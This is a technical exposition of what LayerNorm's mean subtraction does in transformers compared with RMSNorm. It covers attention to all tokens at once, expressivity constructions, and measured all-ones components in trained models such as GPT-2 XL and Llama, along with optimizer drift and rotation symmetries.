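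A model also trains W_Q and W_K separately, and their product can be zero even if neither matrix is. At d = 8 with one head, W = 0 if the columns of W_K all lie in a 4-dimensional subspace and the columns of W_Q lie in the subspace orthogonal to it. Choosing the subspace takes 16 numbers and filling in the columns takes 64, so these solutions have 80 of the two matrices' combined 128 dimensions. With the projection, only the centered matrices need to satisfy the condition, so the solutions have 88 dimensions. By this count, the projection's advantage at d = 8 is even smaller, at 8 dimensions out of 128, and it also shrinks as d grows.

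A low-rank head may also be unable to use the all-ones solution exactly. Its effective query is W_Kᵀ times the ordinary query, up to scale, so it always lies in the space spanned by the rows of W_K, and the solution requires that space to contain **1**. With one head and d = 8, the rows normally span all 8 dimensions, so the space contains **1**. With 128 random rows in 4,096 dimensions, projecting **1** onto the space keeps on average only about 3% of its squared length. Short queries are a much easier way for such a head to weigh all tokens equally.

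In wide models, a nonzero query can give equal attention on the majority task even without the projection. The task has only 20 classes, so if each class has one vector, the effective query only has to score those 20 vectors equally, not every possible vector. This imposes 19 conditions. At d = 8 without the projection, only a zero query meets them if the vectors are in general position. Once d reaches 20, there is always a nonzero solution, and at d = 4,096 the solutions form a space of at least 4,077 dimensions. Much of the projection's advantage on this task could therefore disappear at quite modest widths. In ordinary language, the vectors depend on context and vastly outnumber the dimensions, so a nonzero query generally can't score them all equally without the projection.

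### What later papers add

Later papers cite the majority result without repeating the experiment. Wu and colleagues summarize it as showing that LayerNorm makes the most frequent token easier to compute. But their analysis treats LayerNorm as scaling only, so it can't test what the projection adds. Gupta and colleagues cite Brody and colleagues for the geometry of LayerNorm but do not discuss equal attention, even though they conclude that mean subtraction is dispensable. In 2026, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* still described the benefits of centering as debated. Its test of centering used MLPs without attention.

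A useful replication would be to train the same model with LayerNorm and true RMSNorm at d = 8, 16, 32 and 64, and to vary the number of classes separately. If the 20 classes explain the fading, the gap should narrow around d = 20 and reappear when there are more classes than dimensions.

### Why the all-ones vector and not a learned direction

Brody and colleagues end by asking why the keys should be orthogonal to **1** rather than to a direction that each layer learns, and what would happen if the keys had to be orthogonal to several directions.

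The equal-attention argument works for any fixed direction. If we replace P with I − nnᵀ, where n is any fixed vector of length 1, every normalized vector is orthogonal to n, and an effective query along n gives them all a score of zero. Gupta and colleagues call the all-ones direction "arbitrarily chosen", which is accurate for this purpose. Its practical advantage is that removing it only requires subtracting the mean, with no parameters to store or train.

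LayerNorm with a gain already comes close to the first proposal. Its output has no component along one direction, and each layer's gains can make that any direction with no zero coordinates. But the gains also stretch the rest of the output, so the layer can't choose the direction independently of that stretching, and LayerNorm still deletes the component along **1** from its input.

If the normalization removes k directions, equal attention leaves d² − (d − k)² = k(2d − k) dimensions of W free. At d = 8, removing two directions instead of one raises this number from 15 to 28, or 44% of the matrix. At d = 4,096, removing two leaves only about 0.1% of the matrix free. Attention can also read one dimension fewer for each direction removed, so a model with d = 8 would lose a quarter of its input to make averaging easier. In a wide model, both the loss and the benefit would be almost zero.

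## What mean subtraction costs in the functions a network can represent

Mean subtraction barely limits what a network can compute, because about one extra coordinate of width makes up for what the subtraction removes. For the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer, this follows from folding. Similar results hold for a single LayerNorm between two linear layers and for an MLP with a normalization next to its activation function.

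### LayerNorm as length normalization

Length normalization divides a nonzero vector x by its length ‖x‖. Apart from a constant factor and the gain, this is RMSNorm. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* proves that a LayerNorm in d dimensions, with suitable linear maps before and after it, computes length normalization in d − 1 dimensions. The proof leaves out the gain, the bias and ε.

It uses the orthogonal matrix mentioned earlier, here called Q. The last column of Q is **1**/√d, so the entries of every other column sum to zero. Starting from a vector x with d − 1 coordinates, the computation has three steps:

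1. Append a zero to x and multiply by Q. The result z combines only the first d − 1 columns, so its mean is zero. Q preserves length, so ‖z‖ = ‖x‖.
2. Apply LayerNorm. There is no mean to subtract, so the output is √d · z/‖x‖.
3. Multiply by Qᵀ, which undoes Q, then drop the last coordinate and divide by √d. The result is x/‖x‖.

With the axes given earlier for d = 4, the vector (2, 4, 0) becomes (3, −1, 1, −3). LayerNorm returns about (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34), and the last step turns this into (0.45, 0.89, 0), which is (2, 4, 0) divided by its length.

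The same matrix gives the converse. If E consists of the first d − 1 columns of Q, then Eᵀx lists the coordinates of Px along the mean-zero axes, and

LayerNorm(x) = √d · E(Eᵀx/‖Eᵀx‖).

LayerNorm in d dimensions and length normalization in d − 1 dimensions can therefore represent exactly the same functions when the linear maps before and after them are freely chosen. Mean subtraction is linear, so all of LayerNorm's nonlinearity comes from the division.

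### What the division can compute

Dividing by the length is enough to solve XOR, a standard test of nonlinearity. The task is to separate the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no straight line can do. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* gives a geometric solution that amounts to mapping (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, ½). Both points of the first class map to (0, 0.5), and the other two map to (−0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.5). After dividing each result by its length, the last coordinate is 1 for the first class and about 0.58 for the other.

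A network of linear and LayerNorm layers can repeat steps of this kind to fit any labels on m distinct points, with only three neurons per layer and a depth that grows at most linearly with m. The construction uses two coordinates, so RMSNorm would need only two neurons, but LayerNorm needs a third because centering removes a dimension. A two-neuron LayerNorm would not be enough for this construction, since its output depends only on which coordinate was larger.

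RMSNorm avoids LayerNorm's drop in effective complexity because its outputs lie on a sphere whose points span all d dimensions, while LayerNorm's outputs lie in a flat subspace. In Chun's experiments on surfaces with one dimension fewer than the surrounding space, any nonzero curvature prevented this drop.

### Storing values in cancelling pairs

Researchers often choose a transformer's weights by hand to prove that it can carry out an algorithm. Mean subtraction complicates these proofs because changing one coordinate shifts all the others. A common remedy is to store every value with its negative, which keeps the mean at zero.

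*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) replaces each vector a with (a, −a). The query and key matrices gain columns of zeros, so queries and keys depend only on the first half. The value matrix gains a negated copy of itself, so attention outputs both v and −v. The MLP weights change similarly.

If a network stores (3, 1), LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1), which shows only that the first number was larger. If the network doubles the vector by adding the negative of each number, LayerNorm turns the resulting (3, 1, −3, −1) into about (1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45), which preserves the ratio of 3 to 1. The change of scale doesn't matter in the paper's constructions, because multiplying a layer's activations by any positive number leaves the final decision the same. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) uses the same doubling to replace LayerNorm with plain length normalization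 throughout a proof.

A network can undo mean subtraction when the mean is nonzero but known in advance. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, store true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). Every such vector has mean ½ and standard deviation ½, so a gain of ½ and a bias of ½ restore it exactly. This fails once the network stores counts, whose sizes vary with the input. After that, the proof represents a count x as (x, −x) and truth values as (δ, −δ) and (−δ, δ), where δ can be any positive number, so LayerNorm can rescale the vectors without turning true into false.

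### A code that LayerNorm leaves unchanged

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate a Boolean circuit by writing out enough intermediate steps. Their main construction leaves out LayerNorm and stores only the values 0, 1 and −1. To add LayerNorm, they replace each value with four coordinates:

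| Value | Code | Sum | Mean square | Average of first two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every code has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so LayerNorm subtracts 0, divides by 1 and returns the code unchanged. The same is true of any number of codes joined end to end, such as (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) for the values 1 and 0. This assumes a gain of 1, a bias of 0 and no ε. PyTorch's default ε makes the output about five parts in a million too small, and a gain of √(1 + ε) corrects this exactly.

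The four-coordinate code works better here than simple pairs because 0 contributes as much variance as 1 or −1. Simple pairs would store 0 as (0, 0), which adds nothing to the variance. The values 1 and 1 would become (1, −1, 1, −1), which LayerNorm leaves unchanged, but 1 and 0 would become (1, −1, 0, 0), which it scales up to (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0).

Li and colleagues read a value back by taking "the average of the new representation". This average must cover just the first two coordinates, since the average of all four is always zero. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses the same construction to keep LayerNorm from affecting its proofs.

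### Putting the rescaling to use

Yang and colleagues, whose cookbook collects many such techniques, write that a construction can't circumvent LayerNorm completely. With no bias and equal gains, LayerNorm multiplies all cancelling pairs by a common factor, which can vary from one input to another. If truth values are stored as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the variance is fixed too, so the factor is the same for every input.

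Some constructions benefit from the rescaling. One technique in the cookbook, the layer-norm hash, stores a number x as

LayerNorm(x, 1, −x, −1) = √(2/(x² + 1)) · (x, 1, −x, −1).

Dividing all four inputs by the same positive number does not change the result. This is useful because attention computes averages, so at position i a network may have x/i and 1/i available but not x itself. For x = 3 and i = 10, the input (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) gives the same output as (3, 1, −3, −1). Each value is paired with its negative, so the mean is already zero and subtracting it changes nothing. LayerNorm's division then removes the factor 1/i. The dot product of two hashes is largest when they encode the same number, so an attention layer can use hashes to look up a particular position.

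LayerNorm normalizes the whole stream vector, so other values stored in it would affect the scale of the hash. Yang and colleagues prevent this by adding a linear map before LayerNorm that sets the other values to zero.

These encodings use two or four coordinates per value, far more than centering requires, since the matrix Q protects k values with only k + 1 coordinates. Pairs are easier to work with because each value keeps its own coordinate, and a constant factor in width doesn't affect theorems about how width grows with input length.

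### Approximating an ordinary MLP

*Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (October 2026) measures the effect of mean subtraction by counting neurons. It takes an MLP with one hidden layer of N neurons and no normalization, inserts a single normalization before or after the activation function, and determines how many neurons the new network needs to approximate the original as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs. In the main cases, the new network needs N + 1 neurons with RMSNorm and N + 2 with LayerNorm.

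The extra neurons make the normalization almost linear. For RMSNorm, the construction appends a large constant M to the hidden vector h. After normalization, multiplying the first N coordinates by M/√(N + 1) gives

h/√(1 + ‖h‖²/M²).

As M grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the result approaches h, with an error of at most ‖h‖³/(2M²). A large M places all the vectors far from the origin in nearly the same direction, so normalization projects them onto a small, almost flat patch of the sphere.

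LayerNorm would subtract a mean that depends on h, so the construction appends two coordinates instead. If s is the sum of the coordinates of h, they are

−s/2 + M and −s/2 − M.

The two halves of −s cancel the sum of h, and the terms M and −M cancel each other while making the vector long. LayerNorm therefore has nothing to subtract. After multiplication by √2 · M/√(N + 2), the first N coordinates are

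h/√(1 + (‖h‖² + s²/2)/(2M²)),

and the error is at most ‖h‖(‖h‖² + s²/2)/(4M²).

For h = (3, 1) and M = 10, the RMSNorm input is (3, 1, 10), and the recovered vector is about (2.86, 0.95). The LayerNorm input is (3, 1, 8, −12), whose entries sum to zero, and the recovered vector is about (2.87, 0.96). With M = 100, both methods recover h to within 0.002 in each coordinate.

Smaller widths than these don't work in general, whatever the weights. Suppose N = 1 and the network has to return its input, a number between −1 and 1. RMSNorm on one coordinate keeps only the sign, and LayerNorm on two coordinates keeps only which is larger. Either way, the network has just two possible outputs, except at the single point where it switches between them, so its largest error is at least ½. The paper proves the same bound for every N when RMSNorm has at most N coordinates or LayerNorm has at most N + 1.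 Scaling accounts for one of LayerNorm's two extra coordinates, and centering accounts for the other.

### Normalizing after the activation function

If LayerNorm comes after the activation function, the construction needs a different way to cancel the mean. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so it can't output −M, and the network can't use the linear weights before the ReLU to make the ReLU outputs sum to zero.

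The construction cancels the mean in the output weights instead. Suppose an output gives two features weights of 2 and 1. Subtracting μ from both features lowers the output by 3μ. The construction adds a constant feature with weight −3, so the weights sum to zero and subtracting μ from all three features doesn't change the output. A change to the output bias offsets the constant feature's own contribution. The other extra neuron supplies M.

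Without −M to balance M, the variance includes a term proportional to M times the sum of the features, so the error shrinks more slowly than with RMSNorm. In the table, C is a constant that depends on the original MLP and can differ between entries.

| Position of the normalization | RMSNorm neurons | LayerNorm neurons | RMSNorm error | LayerNorm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a common activation function, with a learned gain | N + 1 | N + 2 | C/M² | C/M² |
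| After an unbounded activation function, such as ReLU | N + 1 | N + 2 | C/M² | C/M |
| After a bounded activation function, such as tanh | N + r | N + 2r | C/r | C/r |

A bounded function such as tanh can't output a large M, so the construction uses many small constants instead. For RMSNorm, it uses r copies of one value. For LayerNorm, it uses r copies of each of two different values, because centering would cancel most of the effect of a single repeated value. The paper leaves open whether these larger widths are necessary.

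The researchers also used these formulas to build the networks, without training, for 24 random MLPs with 4 to 32 hidden neurons. When the normalization followed a ReLU, the error fell roughly as M^−1.998 with RMSNorm and M^−0.953 with LayerNorm, close to the predicted M^−2 and M^−1. Ordinary MLPs that are wide enough can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so MLPs with either normalization can too.

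These results cover a single normalization with exact arithmetic and no ε. Rounding can matter when M is large. For h = (3, 1) and M = 1,000, the LayerNorm input should be (3, 1, 998, −1002). Bfloat16 rounds this to (3, 1, 1000, −1000), which has mean 1. LayerNorm subtracts that mean, so the network recovers about (2, 0) instead of (3, 1). The RMSNorm input, (3, 1, 1000), needs no rounding.

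## How much trained models write along the all-ones direction

In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, layers can write along **1** but can't read what is there. In an RMSNorm model they can do both. To find out how large the component along **1** is in practice, Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between **1** and each vector, before and after normalization, using the same seven language models and Wikipedia text as for the vector lengths given earlier. The angle is 90° when the coordinates have mean zero, larger when the mean is negative, and smaller when it is positive. The table gives averages and standard deviations across all layers.

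| Model | Width d | Normalization | Before normalization | After a block's first normalization | After its second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | LayerNorm | 101.48° ± 3.20 | 89.95° ± 1.30 | 89.63° ± 1.30 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 2,048 | LayerNorm | 89.63° ± 1.84 | 88.85° ± 1.82 | 89.47° ± 1.84 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | LayerNorm | 89.88° ± 1.84 | 88.74° ± 1.81 | 89.39° ± 1.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4,096 | LayerNorm | 88.74° ± 1.68 | 89.59° ± 1.69 | – |
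| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | LayerNorm | 89.27° ± 1.58 | 89.02° ± 1.57 | 88.97° ± 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | RMSNorm | 89.47° ± 0.15 | 89.48° ± 0.14 | 89.72° ± 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | RMSNorm | 90.01° ± 0.15 | 90.15° ± 0.15 | 89.97° ± 0.15 |

Before normalization, six of the seven models have average angles within 1.3° of 90°. GPT-2 XL is the exception, at 101.48°.

The mean of a vector's coordinates divided by their root mean square equals cos θ, and the share of the vector's squared length along **1** is cos² θ. At GPT-2 XL's average angle, cos θ is about −0.20, so the share is about 4%. Its stream vectors have an average length of 237, so their coordinates average roughly −1.2.

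### What chance predicts

Two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The fractions of a vector's squared length along d orthogonal axes add up to 1, so a random direction accounts for 1/d of it on average. The cosine of the angle between the vector and that direction is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. Near 90°, the cosine almost equals the angle's distance from 90° in radians, and a radian is 57.3°. The angle therefore averages 90°, with a standard deviation of about 57.3°/√d, which is 1.43° at d = 1,600, 1.27° at d = 2,048 and 0.90° at d = 4,096.

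GPT-2 XL's average angle is about 8 such spreads from 90°, and the 4% of squared length along the all-ones direction is more than 60 times the 0.06% expected by chance. GPT-J's average is 1.4 spreads from 90°, and the other five models' averages are each less than one spread away.

The average angle can hide part of the component, because tokens with positive and negative means cancel out. They don't cancel in the squared length. If the average angle is a and the standard deviation is s, both in degrees, the average share along **1** is about

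((a − 90)² + s²)/57.3².

| Model | Share of squared length along **1** | Chance share, 1/d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.3% | 0.063% | 69 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.11% | 0.049% | 2.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.10% | 0.049% | 2.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.13% | 0.024% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.09% | 0.024% | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.009% | 0.024% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0007% | 0.024% | 0.03 |

By this estimate, the vectors in all five LayerNorm models have a larger component along **1** than chance predicts, and those in both RMSNorm models have a smaller one. The Llama models could have learned to keep their means small, as RMSNorm allows. But their narrow spread of 0.15° could also arise because each model's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so that their angles with any fixed direction hardly vary. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing **1** with many random directions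 in the same model.

### Why the angles after LayerNorm are not exactly 90°

LayerNorm's normalized vector y is orthogonal to **1**, but Gupta and colleagues measured the angle after LayerNorm applies its gain and bias, which can give the output a nonzero mean. In the earlier example with γ = (2, 1, 1, 1) and no bias, the angle between the output and **1** is about 77°.

Once the gain γ is applied, but before the bias is added, LayerNorm's output is orthogonal to (1/γ₁, ..., 1/γ_d) rather than to **1**. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, looked for this direction in the output of the final normalization step. In nine LayerNorm models with random starting weights, it matched the direction of least variance to four decimal places. This is a weak test of the gain's effect, because gains normally start at 1, which makes the direction **1**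 itself. In trained vision models with unequal gains, such as DINOv2-base, the direction of least variance followed the reciprocal gains. The two directions did not match in five RMSNorm models.

In four of the LayerNorm models, the spread of the angles is almost the same before and after normalization, such as 1.58° and 1.57° in Pythia-6.9B. LayerNorm removes the original component along **1**, so the later spread comes entirely from the gain and bias and has no obvious reason to match the earlier one. A match is less surprising in the Llama models, since RMSNorm keeps the component. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss the match in the LayerNorm models. It is a reason for caution about the smaller shares in the second table, which depend mostly on the spread, but GPT-2 XL's 4% follows from its average angle alone.

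### Angles during training

The paper's later version, published at the EACL conference in 2026, adds training runs. Gupta and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture in four sizes on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They trained a LayerNorm version and an RMSNorm version of each size, keeping the other settings the same.

| Parameters | Layers | Width d | Steps | Chance spread |
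|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 100,000 | 2.53° |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 100,000 | 2.07° |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 50,000 | 1.79° |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 50,000 | 1.27° |

They saved each model every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000, then every 10,000 steps. They ran one million Wikipedia tokens through the saved models and measured angles with **1** and with two random vectors. One random vector had the same length as **1** and the other had a different length, but length doesn't affect angles, so the two are just random directions.

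In the 1-billion-parameter models, the angle with **1** averaged about 90° at every checkpoint with either normalization, and the random directions gave similar results. Since only the normalization differed within each pair, these results are better evidence than a comparison between Llama and Pythia, which also differ in data and design. They suggest that a LayerNorm model doesn't have to develop a mean as large as GPT-2 XL's.

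Two random directions are a small control group, however. If M is the average of xxᵀ/‖x‖² over a sample of stream vectors x, then the average share along any unit vector u is uᵀMu. Once researchers have M, they could compare **1** with thousands of random directions without running the model again, and report the percentage with a smaller share than **1**.

### Measurements in other models

Published angle measurements appear to stop at Llama-3-8B, released in 2024. Gupta and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter cap as a limitation and attribute it to storage, since the recorded vectors for Llama-3-8B took up about 4 TB. Anyone who needs only the angles can avoid storing the vectors by computing each one's mean and length as the model runs.

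Shirodkar and Narayanan studied newer models, with up to 35 billion parameters, but looked for directions with little variance and did not report the stream's mean. The conversion of Orion to the Llama architecture gives some independent support, since Orion's activations also had means near zero.

An older measurement shows that a trained network can have means much larger than chance predicts. Since μ/σ = cot θ, the average means given earlier for part of Zhang and Sennrich's recurrent translation model correspond to angles of roughly 116° with RMSNorm and 109° with LayerNorm. These activations come from inside a recurrent cell, which has no residual stream, so they don't contradict the transformer results.

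### Whether mean subtraction is redundant

Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant in both training and use. They argue that removing the component along **1** would be justified only if models had an unusually large component there, and that most models do not. They acknowledge that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, but point out that hidden vectors come from a particular distribution and need not behave like random ones, so measuring them is still informative. They found that **1** behaves much like an arbitrary direction in the models they measured, except GPT-2 XL.

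The all-ones direction could still matter to the model's predictions despite its small share of the stream's squared length. Almost any single direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream contains only a tiny share, yet the model needs most of them.

An average angle of 90° also doesn't show whether tokens differ from each other. If half the tokens were at 80° and half at 100°, the average would be 90°, but the sign of the mean would divide the tokens into two groups, and an RMSNorm model could use this information. Llama-3-8B's spread is small, but it may still be large enough to read. RMSNorm scales each vector to length 64 before applying the gain, so its dot product with a weight row of length 1 along **1** would vary by about 0.17. Values along a typical direction have a size of about 1, so a weight six times as large would make up the difference.

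A more direct test for RMSNorm models would be to remove the component along **1** wherever a layer reads the residual stream and measure the change in loss. Repeating this with random directions would show whether the loss depends more or less on **1** than on other directions.

The conclusion is correct for pre-norm LayerNorm models in use, but it doesn't depend on the angles, because Jiang and colleagues' folding removes the subtraction exactly, even in GPT-2 XL. The angles matter only if someone replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing the weights. At GPT-2 XL's average angle, the centered part of RMSNorm's output would be only 2% shorter than LayerNorm's output, but every coordinate would also shift by −0.20 before the gain, and the weights that follow were trained without that shift.

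A small all-ones component in a trained model doesn't show that centering had no effect during training. Centering also removes the mean of the gradient that passes back through LayerNorm. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect by subtracting the mean as usual but treating it as a constant when computing gradients.

| Task | Measure | Usual gradient | Mean treated as constant |
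|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | BLEU | 28.4 | 28.3 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| English–Vietnamese translation | BLEU | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| Text prediction (Enwiki8) | Bits per character (lower is better) | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Movie reviews (RT) | Accuracy | 76.66% | 75.02% |
| Movie reviews (SST5) | Accuracy | 40.54% | 40.99% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 99.09% | 99.25% |
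| Sentence parsing (PTB) | Accuracy | 89.19% | 89.45% |

The change improved four results and worsened three. Treating the standard deviation as a constant instead made the English–German model fail to train. Re-centering the gradient therefore seems to matter little, which supports Gupta and colleagues. But the experiment kept the subtraction in the forward pass, so it tests only how centering affects the gradient.

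Any benefit from centering could also come very early in training. Shvetsov and colleagues found that the drift toward negative weights, which they argue centering suppresses, is largest in the first iterations, but Gupta and colleagues' first checkpoint comes after 1,000 steps. RMSNorm models, which don't center, perform about as well as LayerNorm models, and this is better evidence that training can do without centering.

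### What gradient descent does to the component

In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, the loss does not push the layers to write more or less along **1**, because its gradient with respect to the residual stream is orthogonal to **1** at every token and layer.

This carries over to the weights. Suppose a layer writes Wh + b, and let gₜ be the gradient with respect to what it writes at token t. The gradient for column j of W is

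Σₜ hₜⱼ gₜ,

where hₜⱼ is coordinate j of h at token t. The entries of every gₜ sum to zero, so the entries of this gradient do too. The same is true of the gradient for b. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so it never changes the sum of a column of W or the sum of b. For example, if a column is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the update is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2), the new column is (2.8, 1.1, 0.3, −0.2), which still sums to 4.

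The layer's output has mean w̄ · h + b̄, where w̄ is the vector of column means of W and b̄ is the mean of b. Gradient descent leaves w̄ and b̄ at their starting values, but the output's mean can still change as training changes h.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that if adding the same number to every parameter in a group never changes the loss, gradient descent in the limit of small steps conserves the group's sum. For this symmetry, finite steps conserve the sum too. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, makes the sum decay exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the data. Kunin and colleagues tested this on the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, where softmax creates the same symmetry. Their formula predicted the column sums throughout training almost perfectly from the starting values.

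With weight decay λ and learning rate η, each step multiplies w̄ by 1 − ηλ. If λ = 0.1 and η averages 0.0003, then after 100,000 steps w̄ is about 5% of its original size. A LayerNorm model trained by plain gradient descent with weight decay should therefore write very little along **1**.

Dropout on a layer's output is an exception to this rule because it breaks the symmetry, just as it prevents exact folding during training. GPT-2's shared embedding table is another exception because the embeddings also serve as output weights, which multiply the final LayerNorm's output. That output can have a nonzero mean after the gain and bias, so the loss can depend on the embeddings' means.

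### How Adam can move it

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, and the conservation rule fails for these optimizers. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient (its momentum) by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones.

Suppose the gradient for one column stays at (3, −1, −1, −1). Plain gradient descent changes the column's entries by −3η, η, η and η, which sum to zero. Adam divides each gradient entry by its own size, so the changes are −η, η, η and η. These sum to 2η, so the column mean rises by η/2 at each step.

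Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, gives an exact formula for this effect. When the gradients sum to zero, the mean changes at each step by

−η · Cov(s, m),

where m contains the momentum of each entry, s contains the factor by which Adam multiplies it, and the covariance runs over the entries. Kar derives this for the output layer, where the average runs over the tokens in the vocabulary. The algebra needs only gradients that sum to zero, so it also applies to the columns of a matrix that writes to the stream.

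Weight decay limits the drift. If the covariance stayed at a constant value C, the mean would settle at −C/λ. With λ = 0.1, a covariance of 0.005 would eventually give a column mean of −0.05. The drift requires a covariance that mostly keeps the same sign, because one that keeps changing sign would mostly cancel out.

Kar also trained a small classifier for 300 steps with each of 12 optimizers. Plain gradient descent, two forms of momentum and three other methods conserved the mean up to rounding error, while Adam and five other methods clearly changed it. Coupled Adam, introduced in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), was one of the methods that conserved it. It scales all the tokens' updates by a shared average so that they again sum to zero. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes similar drift under Adam along several other directions in weight space that do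 not affect the loss.

### A possible explanation of GPT-2 XL

Adam's drift could explain GPT-2 XL's mean. If the model was trained with Adam, as was standard, a small but persistent imbalance could have pushed the column means or biases in one direction. The loss would not have pushed them back, apart from the effects of dropout and shared embeddings. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Kar tests this hypothesis.

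The main problem with attributing this to Adam is that only GPT-2 XL has such a large mean. Gupta and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the average angle in the 1-billion-parameter LayerNorm model stayed near 90°, so Adam can't be the whole explanation. The length of training, the strength of weight decay or the shared embeddings might also matter. The embeddings seem unlikely to be enough by themselves, because they supply only the stream's starting value, and 96 layers then add their outputs to it.

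Researchers could use GPT-2 XL's published weights to find where the mean comes from. They could calculate w̄ and b̄ for every attention and MLP layer and compare them with the means of the token and position embeddings. If most of the mean comes from the biases, the layers add nearly the same amount for every token. If most of it comes from w̄ · h, the mean depends on the text.

Training the same LayerNorm model twice, once with Adam and once with the Muon optimizer, would test the role of Adam. Kar proves that Muon conserves the mean when gradients sum to zero. Without dropout or weight decay, Muon should therefore leave w̄ at its starting value for every writing matrix, while Adam could change it.

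## Whether the all-ones direction is privileged

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other axes, so that features may align with them. A privileged direction is a single direction treated differently from others, and it can exist without a privileged basis. Saying that LayerNorm privileges the all-ones direction, **1**, can mean that its formula treats **1** differently from other directions, that models store meaningful features along **1**, or that mean subtraction makes the individual coordinate axes special.

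LayerNorm treats the all-ones direction, **1**, differently from other directions by removing the input's component along it, so no layer in a pre-norm model can use a feature stored in that direction. Mean subtraction can't make the coordinate axes special, though they do become special in trained models. Much of the evidence points to the Adam optimizer as one cause.

### Which rotations LayerNorm allows

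If an operation treats all directions alike, rotating its input simply rotates its output. Rotations and reflections correspond to orthogonal matrices Q. RMSNorm without its gain divides x by a number that depends only on ‖x‖, and ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖, so

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q · RMSNorm(x)

for every orthogonal Q. In other words, RMSNorm commutes with every rotation and reflection.

LayerNorm without its gain and bias is RMSNorm(Px). If Q commutes with P, then

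LayerNorm(Qx) = RMSNorm(PQx) = RMSNorm(QPx) = Q · LayerNorm(x).

If Q qualifies, LayerNorm(Q**1**) must be zero because LayerNorm(**1**) is zero. Q**1** must then be a multiple of **1**, and since Q preserves length, it is either **1** or −**1**. The entries of Q**1** are the row sums of Q, so the rows must all sum to 1 or all sum to −1. Multiplying Q**1** = ±**1** by Qᵀ shows that the columns have the same sum. Conversely, every orthogonal matrix with these sums commutes with **11**ᵀ and therefore with P.

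LayerNorm commutes only with rotations and reflections that map **1** to **1** or −**1**. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate, for example, is a reflection that fails this condition, since it turns (1, 1, 1) into (−1, 1, 1). RMSNorm returns both vectors unchanged, while LayerNorm returns zero for (1, 1, 1) and about (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) for (−1, 1, 1).

A rotation in d dimensions has one free angle for each pair of axes, or d(d − 1)/2 in total. A rotation that keeps **1** fixed can turn only the mean-zero subspace, which has d − 1 dimensions, so it has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free angles. The difference is

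d(d − 1)/2 − (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 = d − 1,

which is how many numbers it takes to specify where a rotation sends **1**.

For d = 3, the freedom falls from three angles to one. RMSNorm allows turns about any axis, but LayerNorm allows only turns about the line through (1, 1, 1). A turn of 60° about this line has the matrix with rows

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

Each row and column of the matrix sums to 1. The matrix maps (3, 0, 0) to (2, 2, −1), which also has mean 1 and variance 2. LayerNorm's outputs for the two vectors are about (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, −1.41), and the same 60° rotation maps the first output to the second.

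LayerNorm removes a fraction 2/d of the rotation angles, so wide models lose very little freedom. At d = 768, it removes 767 of 294,528 angles, or 0.26%.

### How gains and folding change the symmetry

Gains restrict the allowed rotations much more than mean subtraction does. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 2 and 1. After a 45° rotation in their plane, the same operation becomes the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which mixes the two coordinates, and gains can't do that.

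Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves which orthogonal changes of coordinates remain possible when the gains stay in place.

| Normalization | Without gains | With gains in place |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | All rotations and reflections | Reordering coordinates and reversing the sign of any of them |
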